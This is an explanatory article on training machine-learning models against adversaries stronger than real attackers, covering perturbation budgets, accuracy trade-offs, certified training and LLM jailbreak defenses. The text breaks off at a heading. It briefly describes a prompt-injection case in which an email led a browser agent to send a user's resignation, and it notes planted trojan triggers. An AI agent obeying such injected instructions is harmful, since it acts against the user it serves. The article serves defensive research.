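# When it is justified to train AI systems against a stronger-than-realistic adversary

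## What a stronger-than-realistic adversary is

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models more resistant to attack. During training, an adversary (in practice a search program that the developer runs) looks for the inputs or changes that most damage the model's behavior, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The adversary is stronger than realistic if it can do things that no attacker will be able to do after release, which is often the case. For example, someone who uses a chatbot through a website can type any text into it but cannot edit its hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes between reading a prompt and producing an answer. Some developers nevertheless train against an adversary that can edit them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) do this in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial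 Training*, and they say that an attacker with such access is not the threat they have in mind. Whether the extra strength is justified depends on when it improves protection against real attacks and how much ordinary capability the model loses.

### Where an adversary can act

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. Successive layers of the network then transform these vectors into hidden activations. The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, determine how each layer does this. An adversary can alter the tokens, embeddings, activations or weights, or can set up the whole situation in which the model operates.

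| What the adversary changes | Example | Who could do it to a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Rewording a request, appending a string of odd characters, altering pixels | Anyone who can send the model an input |
| Embeddings | Shifting each token's vector slightly, usually to a point that matches no token | Someone running their own copy of the model |
| Hidden activations | Adding a vector to the output of a middle layer | Someone running their own copy of the model |
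| Weights | Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples | Someone who holds the weights, and to some extent customers of a fine-tuning service |
| Scenario | Staging an artificial situation that tempts or pressures the model harder than ordinary use | Users and third parties, for some situations only |

Which attacks are realistic depends on how the developer releases the model. Once the weights are public, anyone who downloads them can edit embeddings, activations and the weights themselves. If the developer offers the model only through a website, users can attack it only through the inputs they send.

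### Adversarial training step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, and most later work uses their form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number measuring how wrong the model is on an input x with correct answer y. Adversarial training puts a second search inside the first:

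min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over examples, and the formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Given a photograph of a cat and fixed weights, the adversary searches S, the set of changes it can make, for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible. For images, S is commonly every change that shifts no pixel's value by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph, and the two steps alternate over many photographs.

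The usual search method for the inner step is projected gradient descent. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly computes the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel, then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step goes over the budget, it moves back to the nearest permitted point. The developer then trains on the altered image as an ordinary example, ignoring that the adversary would choose differently once the weights change. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input. The theorem assumes that the search found the worst case, which it seldom does in a neural network.

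Adversarial training for chatbots has the same structure but a different loss. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), the adversary looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The developer then adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while also training on ordinary conversations so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The structure is also the same when the adversary edits activations. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the adversary pushes the activations toward agreement with an undesirable statement about the model's personality, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

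### Why a larger attack set should help

Two sets of attacks matter. The realistic attack set T contains everything an attacker in deployment could actually do to the system. The training attack set S contains everything the adversary may do during training. For any attack set A, write R_A(θ) for the risk under A, meaning the expected loss when the adversary picks the worst option in A for each input:

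R_A(θ) = E [ max over a in A of L(θ, x, y, a) ]

L(θ, x, y, a) is the loss after the adversary applies attack a. Whenever S contains T, R_T(θ) ≤ R_S(θ) for every choice of weights. Suppose that on some input the attacks in T produce losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and S adds a third attack with a loss of 0.9. The worst-case loss is 0.5 over T and 0.9 over S. Adding attacks cannot lower the maximum loss on any input, so it cannot lower the average of those maximums. A set S that contains T and more is a relaxation of T, and a model with low risk on the relaxation must also have low risk on the real attacks.

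The inequality also explains a common error in testing. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that researchers usually test only a small ball of changes around an image, which is just part of the full set of adversarial examples, so the test understates the true risk. Choosing S too large at least errs on the safe side, though two things can still go wrong.

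First, nobody can compute R_S exactly for a large network by searching. A developer sees only the loss on the attacks that a particular search found, which can be well below R_S and also below R_T. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that adversary. When they attacked published image defenses with a search that does not rely on exact gradients, the accuracy of one of them, PixelDefend, fell from 75 percent to under 10 percent. They found no comparable drop in the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group, which had scored 47 percent.

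Training against a search can itself produce obscurity, because a model can lower its training loss by becoming hard to search. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a handwritten-digit classifier on three types of gradient-based attack. It appeared to resist all three, but attacks that didn't use gradients cut its accuracy to 52 percent. Developers also tend to stop the inner search early to save time, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to that search can send the weight update in a misleading direction.

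Some searches for attacks miss more than others. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which suggests that much worse attacks are at least hard to find by following gradients. A firm guarantee requires an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which no missed attack can exceed. The method in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) computes such a limit.

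The other problem would remain even with a perfect search. Let θ_S be the weights that minimize R_S and θ_T the weights that minimize R_T. Then

R_T(θ_T) ≤ R_T(θ_S) ≤ R_S(θ_S)

The middle term is the risk that users face after training on the larger set, and the left-hand term is the risk that training on the realistic set could have achieved. These two risks can be far apart.

Tramèr and Boneh constructed a simple case in which they differ greatly. Each example carries one strong clue, which points to the right answer with high probability (say 95 percent), and many weak clues, each only slightly informative. An attacker who can nudge every clue a little can overturn all the weak clues at once but cannot flip the strong one. An attacker who can make one large change can flip the strong clue but has little effect on the weak ones taken together. If real attackers can only nudge, a classifier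 that reads the strong clue alone is right 95 percent of the time. If the training adversary can choose between nudges and one large change, no classifier can get its worst-case error below one half. A classifier that always gives the same answer already achieves one half, so it scores better on R_S than the classifier that reads the strong clue.

Results on real data are less severe than this. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on digits and small photographs, models trained on several attack types together usually made 5 to 10 percent more errors than models trained on each type alone. *SecPO* (2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, found a similar shortfall in language models. Attacks succeeded 2.2 to 7.0 percent of the time after training on embedding attacks, compared with 1.8 percent after training on fixed text attacks.

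### Extra powers and extra resources

Editing activations is an extra power because it adds attacks to S that are not in T. Developers can also give the adversary extra resources, such as more attempts, computing time or knowledge of the model, while limiting it to attacks that an outsider could carry out. These resources make the search through S more thorough without adding attacks to it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes a similar distinction in its taxonomy of attacks, which classifies an attacker's capabilities (control of the training data, the test inputs or the model) separately from the attacker's knowledge. NIST describes full knowledge as a very strong assumption that is useful mainly for testing systems against the worst case.

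OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversary with many extra resources but no extra power over the model. Atlas is a browser in which an AI agent can read pages and act for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to write malicious instructions into things such as emails. This attacker could test drafts repeatedly in a simulator before committing to one, and after each test it could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. But the agent received only text that an outsider could have written. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this kind and released it to all Atlas users.

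A network trained against a well-informed adversary can also withstand a poorly informed one more often. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small photographs classified 46 percent of images correctly under the strongest attack with full access to the network, and more than 64 percent when the attacker lacked that access. Giving the training adversary extra resources is fairly easy to justify, because another attacker with more time or money might find the same attack. Extra powers, such as the ability to edit activations, need a separate justification because a website's visitor can't gain them by spending more money.

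### Stronger, or merely different

An adversary with extra powers may still lack some that a realistic adversary has. Xhonneux and colleagues define both sets for a prompt of n tokens. A suffix attack appends m new tokens of the attacker's choice. Their embedding adversary moves each of the n existing vectors by at most ε, which lets it reach points that no text can. But it cannot append tokens, so S does not contain T and the inequality above does not apply as it stands.

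Even if S does not contain T, R_T is still at most R_S if every realistic attack has a counterpart in S that does at least as much damage. Coverage is the degree to which the training attack set meets this condition. If S contains T, coverage is complete whatever the model's weights. Otherwise, coverage depends on the weights, which training changes, so a developer has to check it on the finished model with held-out attacks (ones not used in training).

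Results of such checks differ. Across versions of one small model, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under a text-suffix attack. But *MixAT* (2025) tried a range of text attacks on models trained with embedding attacks, and at least one attack worked on 67.5 to 82.5 percent of harmful requests. For one of those models, Zephyr-7B, starting the embedding attacks from reworded requests during training lowered the figure to 15 percent.

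Training against a stronger version of one attack does little to protect a model from a different kind of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score texts, including rerankers, which put search results in order. In one test, an unrelated sentence was inserted into a relevant passage to see whether the reranker's score went up. It did in 21.1 percent of cases without adversarial training, 20.1 percent after training on embedding attacks and 0.2 percent after training on inserted text. Insertions succeeded slightly more often when training on misspellings and swapped words was stronger.

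The choice of starting examples matters too. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that chatbots which withstand elaborate optimized attacks may still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language. They trace this to training prompts that represent too little of what people actually write. Their own embedding adversary has no limit ε, only a limit on the number of search steps, and they still add a second model to generate more varied prompts. In theory an unlimited ball of embeddings contains every text of the same length, but a search with a fixed number of steps covers far less of it.

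### Reasons and costs

Researchers most often use such an adversary because its attacks take less computation to find. Embeddings and activations vary smoothly, so the adversary can follow a gradient. An adversary that searches over text has to test many candidate wordings, which *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) identifies as the obstacle to running text attacks inside a training loop. In the comparison by Xhonneux and colleagues, finding one adversarial example took about 128 times as much computation with text search as with embedding search, and the whole training run took 299 times as much.

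A developer may also be unable to write T down. New ways of attacking chatbots keep appearing, and a model may contain a trojan, a planted behavior that only a secret trigger brings out. Casper and colleagues hope that failures that are hard to provoke through the input are easier to provoke by disturbing the model's activations, so that training can suppress them before anyone knows the trigger. The last reason is to leave a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to hold more than its expected load, because attackers improve and the developer may underestimate what they can do.

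The first drawback of training against a stronger adversary is a loss of clean performance, which is how well the model does when nobody is attacking it. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the perturbation budget and one other training setting, larger budgets made models more robust but less useful, and at the extreme the models had no usefulness left. This loss doesn't always occur. When Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of adversarial training, their rerankers' average quality score rose from 61.5 to 62.4, while that of their reward models, which grade chatbot answers, fell from 63.3 to 62.9.

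Training against an adversary takes more computation, even when the search needs less than text attacks do. Ten search steps per example make training roughly ten times slower than training with no adversary. Mądry's group found that robust networks also had to be considerably larger than networks that only classify ordinary images well.

Finally, the training may target the wrong threat and leave the model weaker against other attacks. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier on small pixel changes and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. In most training runs, most saved versions of the model resisted those attacks less well than the classifier had before this training.

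## Image classifiers trained on larger perturbations than attackers use

A developer can strengthen the training adversary for an image classifier by raising a single number, the perturbation budget ε, so it is fairly easy to measure how each increase helps and hurts the classifier. Determining which budget matches a real attacker is harder.

### Norm-ball attacks and real attackers

A norm measures the size of a change. The most common one for images, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single color value. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255, the usual choice for small photographs, lets the adversary move every value up or down by up to 8. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The images whose distance from the original is within the budget, ε, form a ball around it, and a norm-ball attack searches that ball for the most damaging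 image. If the ball is small, the altered image still shows the same thing, so researchers can use the original's label to score a classifier.

Real attackers rarely need to stay inside such a ball. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked for a product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or add a large border to get past software that recognizes it, because viewers will put up with the changes. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Spammers make their image attachments from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to.

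A norm-ball adversary is therefore stronger than these attackers in one way, because it can set every pixel exactly, but much weaker in others. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much these weaknesses matter by testing the handwritten-digit classifier from Mądry's group, which other researchers had repeatedly failed to break within its maximum-norm budget. The classifier failed on every image when an attacker could repaint the background but not the digit. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network.

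Raising ε, the limit on perturbation size in training, does not solve the problem of shifted images or repainted backgrounds. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it is a large change in any of the usual norms. If ε were large enough to include the repainted backgrounds, it would also include images of other digits, and a classifier trained to give all these images the same label would get some of them wrong.

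Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training that lowers accuracy on clean images makes this attack easier, so it can reduce security as well as capability. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this argument in the paper. He thinks it also matters whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against many models. He also thinks developers should estimate how often attackers will be present, since "never" and "always" are both unrealistic. The paper reproduces one such estimate, in which a defended classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

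### A worked example of the trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a classifier sometimes has to give up clean accuracy to become robust, however much data it has. Its example has one strong feature and many weak ones, like the example from Tramèr and Boneh in the previous section. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

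Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. One simple rule averages the weak features and answers with the sign of the average. The average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or 1/30, so it almost always has the right sign. An attacker with budget ε does the most damage by shifting every weak feature by ε away from the label, which leaves the average only 0.1 − ε on the correct side of zero. The rule's accuracy is then

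A(ε) = Φ((0.1 − ε) / (1/30)) = Φ(3 − 30ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other simple rule uses only the sign of the strong feature. Its accuracy is 95 percent at every budget below 1, because a smaller shift cannot turn +1 into a negative number.

| Rule | No attack | Budget 0.03 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 98.2% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
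| Strong feature alone | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

If real attackers have a budget of 0.03, a developer who chooses the rule that does better at 0.1 will choose the strong feature. Accuracy is 4.9 percentage points lower than with the average on clean inputs, and 3.2 points lower under the real attack. The strong feature becomes the better rule at a budget of about 0.045, where 3 − 30ε equals 1.645 and both rules are right 95 percent of the time.

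A developer who is unsure of the attackers' perturbation budget can calculate when assuming the larger one gives higher accuracy. Let q be the probability that the budget is 0.1 rather than 0.03, and suppose attackers alter every input. The average of the weak features is then right 98.2 − 48.2q percent of the time, which falls below the other rule's 95 percent when q exceeds about 6.7 percent. If attackers alter only half of the inputs, the two rules' accuracy on unaltered inputs also matters, and the break-even probability rises to about 17 percent.

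This calculation compares only two simple rules, and a mixture of them can do better. Suppose a third rule adds 0.05 times the sign of the strong feature to the average of the weak ones. It is right 99.7 percent of the time with no attack, 98.6 percent at a budget of 0.03 and 89.0 percent at 0.1. Given this option, relying on the strong feature alone is best only if q exceeds about 38 percent. A developer who trains for the larger budget and never tries anything in between could miss a better rule.

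The mixture is right only 6.3 percent of the time at a budget of 0.2 because of a limit proved in Tsipras and colleagues' paper. When the budget is at least 2η, a classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. So a classifier with 99 percent accuracy on clean inputs has at most 19 percent accuracy under attack.

In the same paper's experiments on real images, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depended on the amount of training data. With few examples, it raised clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because it taught the network to ignore irrelevant changes. With the full training sets, clean accuracy fell as the adversary grew stronger.

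### The cost on real images

Recent measurements on photographs show a similar pattern. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a separate copy of a network at each of five perturbation budgets and attacked every copy at all five. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images (small photographs in ten classes) that each copy of ResNet-18, a small standard network, classified correctly under attack by projected gradient descent.

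| Training budget | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 79.3 | 61.4 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

If attackers can only use perturbations up to 2/255, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowers clean accuracy by 7.0 points and accuracy under attack by 3.5 points. If attackers can reach 4/255, training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 makes almost no difference to robustness but lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points. Across the three image datasets and two networks that Hou and Liu tested, training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 changed accuracy against 4/255 attacks by between -0.7 and +0.9 points, and lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 7 points each time.

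Choosing too small a budget can be worse. A network trained at 2/255 classifies 28.7 percent of images correctly under an 8/255 attack, 14.4 points below the network trained for that attack. If attackers alter every image and have a budget of either 2/255 or 8/255, training at 8/255 produces fewer errors on average when the probability of the larger budget is above about 19 percent. But most deployed classifiers also process many unaltered images. Even if every attacker had a budget of 8/255, training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 would reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about a third of all images. These thresholds count every error equally, so a developer who expects a successful attack to do more harm than an ordinary mistake should use lower thresholds.

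Clean accuracy falls faster at still larger budgets. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of ways to make images useless as training data, includes a comparison on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy was 88.3 percent after training at 2/255, 86.4 at 4/255, 80.6 at 8/255 and 60.2 at 16/255. Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced accuracy about ten times as much as doubling it from 2/255 to 4/255.

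*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones to see how general the loss of clean accuracy is. Among models for which the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture was known, the average gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.9 points at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The gap was 4.0 points at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which Bunzel describes as a weaker threat. It was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 points at 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These figures also reflect differences in training data and methods, since the two models in each comparison come from different research groups. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the set classified 93.6 percent of clean images correctly and 75.3 percent under attack, so better methods and larger networks have made the trade-off considerably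 less severe than it is for a ResNet-18.

On easy tasks, the loss of clean accuracy can be too small to notice. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), every handwritten-digit classifier kept a clean accuracy above 99.4 percent, with or without adversarial training. The loss can also be smaller for text than for photographs. When Hou and Liu trained a news classifier against an attack that swaps words, clean accuracy fell only from 94.2 percent with the weakest adversary to 93.1 percent with the strongest. Training against the strongest adversary also helped against weaker attacks. At an intermediate attack strength, the classifier trained this way got 50.2 percent right, compared with 45.9 percent for the one trained at that strength.

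### Small margins and variable budgets

Training with a budget modestly larger than the attackers' sometimes helps image classifiers as well. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that robustness to attacks of size 8/255 improved marginally when the training budget was 1.1 or 1.2 times as large. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) found that robustness to attacks of the same size increased as the training budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255 to 12/255. A plausible reason is that a network resists attacks on its training images better than attacks on new ones, so it needs some margin in training to be as robust as intended in use. This would justify a small excess even if the developer knew the attackers' budget exactly.

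The right budget also differs from image to image. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) let the budget for each training image grow or shrink during training. The average settled at about 11/255, above the usual 8/255, but some images stayed below 8/255. Images close to another class need a small budget, because a slightly larger one would include members of that class. A single large budget is therefore too large for these images and may still be too small for others.

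Hou and Liu's own proposal is a network that takes the budget as an extra input and adjusts its internal processing to match. Told the correct budget each time, it scored 93.9 percent on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.2 percent under the 8/255 attack in their main test, which beats the ordinary network trained at 8/255 on both measures. But the result at the larger budget does not hold up under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. There the new network scored 25.3 percent at 8/255, compared with 31.3 percent for the ordinary one. Part of its apparent robustness probably came from being harder to search, the problem that Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. The network also needs to know the attacker's budget, which a deployed system usually cannot observe. (All of these scores come from searches for errors. Certified accuracy, which counts only images with a proof that no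 attack in the ball succeeds, is a stricter measure.)

### When the perturbation changes the right answer

Adversarial training assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes an image's correct label. If the budget is so large that this is false, the developer is training the network to give wrong answers. *SORA* (2026) used a budget of 3/255 instead of the usual 8/255 for a collection of grayscale tissue images, partly to avoid distorting them so much that their true labels changed.

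In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attacked image classifiers by making small changes that altered what human labelers saw but left the network's answer the same. Some of the networks had been proven to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original (a norm ball), so they were certain to be wrong when a change within that distance altered the correct label. They found that defenses against ordinary norm-ball attacks made networks more vulnerable to this one. Training with an excessive perturbation budget can therefore make a network easier to attack in this way, as well as lowering its accuracy on unmodified images.

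Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, raise a related objection to the proof by Tsipras and colleagues. They count an altered input as a valid adversarial example only if its original label is still the most likely one, given how the data are generated. The adversary in the proof does not have to meet this condition. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 changes the most likely label on fewer than 1 percent of inputs, but this rises to about a third at 0.1 and about 99 percent at 0.2. The strongest form of the trade-off therefore depends on an adversary that largely turns one class into the other. This means the proof cannot show how large the trade-off is for changes that leave a photograph's content intact, although the attack could still do harm, because a real attacker may be able to make the same changes.

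### Attacks on and off the data manifold

Stutz and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss of accuracy to norm-ball attacks moving images off the data manifold. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, and the manifold is the thin, curved subset that a camera or a pen could plausibly produce. For a collection of letters in 1,000 fonts, they knew the manifold exactly because they had generated each image from a letter, a font and settings for rotation, scale, shear and position. They found that norm-ball attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle, and that the nearest natural image to an attacked letter was nearly always the original image.

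They then made an adversary that stayed on the manifold by changing the settings instead of the pixels. It might rotate or stretch a letter until the classifier misread it, and every image it produced could have occurred naturally, so the errors it found were ordinary generalization errors. As the classifiers learned from more data and made fewer mistakes on new images, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary norm-ball attacks on classifiers without adversarial training hardly changed.

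Training against the on-manifold adversary also improved clean accuracy, most of all when there were few training images. With norm-ball training, the network also had to learn to ignore noise patterns, and it needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. Neither kind of training replaces the other. When Stutz and colleagues combined them, the network gained accuracy but lost some robustness to norm-ball attacks, and an attacker who can upload any file does not have to stay on the manifold.

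The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs. Stutz and colleagues approximated it with generative models, and the benefit shrank as the data became harder to model. Generative models have since improved greatly, and *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) used one to train detectors of AI-made images. Adversarial training with on-manifold attacks raised the average score in generalization tests from 79.2 to 94.6, while norm-ball attacks at various budgets produced much smaller gains. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to classes with few examples, and penalizes adversarial examples whose internal representations drift from what a generative model of the class can produce.

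### Attacks outside the ball

There is only weak evidence that training with a large budget protects against attacks nobody has thought of, though a developer might still choose one in that hope. A classifier trained with a very large budget failed on the images with repainted backgrounds, and in the ImageNet experiment by Casper and colleagues, norm-ball training left most saved versions of the classifier weaker against other attacks.

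Pure adversarial training can make a classifier less reliable on accidental damage, such as noise and blur, that it was not trained on. *Generalist++* (2025) used such damage to compare pure adversarial training with a mixture of adversarial and ordinary training. With a small network on CIFAR-10, both scored 75.2 percent. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, the mixture scored 46.4 percent and pure adversarial training 42.1 percent.

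Robust models may also help attackers who target someone else's system. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 image classifiers and found that perturbations built on the adversarially trained ones fooled other models more often. An attacker could download a public robust model, make images that fool it and send them to a different classifier whose weights are secret.

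### Benefits on other tasks

Norm-ball training has a benefit even when there are no attackers. Developers often train a network on a large image collection and then reuse it for a smaller task, which is called transfer learning. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared robust and ordinary ImageNet networks on 12 such tasks. The robust networks did as well or better, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. When the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 81.2 percent with the robust network and 60.1 percent with the ordinary one. When they retrained the whole network, the gap narrowed to 3 points, and there was no clear difference on several other tasks.

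The best budget for transfer was a Euclidean distance of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and it was about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspected that tasks with fine visual detail need small budgets because a network trained at a large budget learns to ignore that detail. To test this, they shrank the images of all 12 tasks to the size of CIFAR-10 images and enlarged them again. The other tasks then responded to the budget in almost the same way as the two CIFAR tasks.

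The benefit probably arises because robust networks rely on features that people also use. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradient of a robust network, drawn as an image, highlights recognizable parts of the object, while that of an ordinary network looks much more like noise. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses this property to steer an image generator toward a chosen class. It uses the gradients of an adversarially trained classifier because they are more likely to add features that look right to a person.

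Robustness might also carry over to new tasks, so a developer could do adversarial training once and reuse the result many times. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified network on artificial data. After adversarial pretraining, a sufficiently deep network can learn a new task from a set of clean examples and approach the best possible robustness on it. Ordinary pretraining cannot achieve this even with unlimited data. The proof covers tasks from a single mathematical family, which are far simpler than recognizing photographs.

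## Certified training: an adversary that sets each layer separately

*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a search that missed a successful attack. Projected gradient descent, run for 200 steps from ten random starting points, found no change within the budget that made a small network misread a handwritten eight. Exhaustive search found one that made the network read it as a two.

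Certified training aims for a proof that no such change exists. The developer calculates an upper limit on the worst-case loss and trains the network to make that limit small. The calculation is fast because it assumes an adversary with an extra power: it can set the values inside the network, choosing each one separately from a computed range. Its options are a relaxation of the real attacks, so a network that withstands them all also withstands every real change. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that verification widens the set of allowed attacks in this way.)

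### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Most of the networks in this research alternate between linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and the function ReLU(z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. IBP carries a range for every value through the network:

1. A pixel with value x starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε.
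2. At a linear layer with weights W and constants b, incoming ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r become ranges with midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU, the function applies to both ends of the range, so −2 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.
4. At the output, the calculation takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still wins, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

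In training, the developer computes the loss from these worst-case scores and lowers it by gradient descent. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, far less than a ten-step search. The bounds are very loose at first, so Gowal and colleagues start with a budget of zero and raise it slowly. They also start with only the ordinary loss, then shift weight to the worst-case loss until the two count equally.

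A tiny network shows where the looseness comes from. It computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 1. Under IBP, x and −x both have the range −1 to 1, so each ReLU unit has the range 0 to 1 and their sum has the range 0 to 2. An adversary that sets the units separately can reach 2, but no input can, because the first unit equals 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1.

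Rewriting the network cannot remove the error completely. A theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) implies that no ReLU network computes the absolute value with exact interval bounds. But *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that, for any continuous function, some network comes arbitrarily close to exact. In principle, then, a network could be both accurate and easy to certify with IBP, but finding one by training is difficult.

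### Smaller weights and lower accuracy

Suppose the tiny network multiplies its output by a weight w and classifies the input as A if the result is below 1.5 and as B otherwise. Inputs between −1.5 and 1.5 belong to A and the rest to B, so w = 1 classifies every input correctly. The developer wants a proof that every input between −1 and 1 is classified as A. The interval bound is 2w, which at w = 1 is above the threshold of 1.5, so the proof fails. Training against the bound pushes w below 0.75, and the proof succeeds. But an input of 1.8 now produces less than 1.35, so the network wrongly classifies it as A. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the proof requires a threshold above 2w, and every input between −2 and 2 is then classified as A.

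In a full-size network, this pressure applies at every layer. The half-width of a range leaving a linear layer depends on the sum of the absolute weights. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) found that most linear layers widened the ranges by a factor of 10 to 100. A network with large weights therefore has output ranges too wide to prove anything.

However, the weights do not always shrink. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tracked one layer of a small digit classifier as the training budget rose from 0 to 0.3. The layer's weights stopped growing and then shrank slightly under an older method based on linear bounds, but they kept growing under the paper's own method, CROWN-IBP, which combines interval and linear bounds. A network can also tighten its bounds by leaving more units at zero,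 and *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that certified networks have fewer active units. If the tiny network dropped its second unit, its interval bound would be exact, but the network would put every negative input in class A.

The network also adapts to the particular calculation used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a digit classifier with IBP at a budget of 0.3. IBP failed to certify 10.7 percent of the test digits, while CROWN, which normally gives much tighter bounds, failed on 65.3 percent.

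### Tighter bounds can produce worse networks

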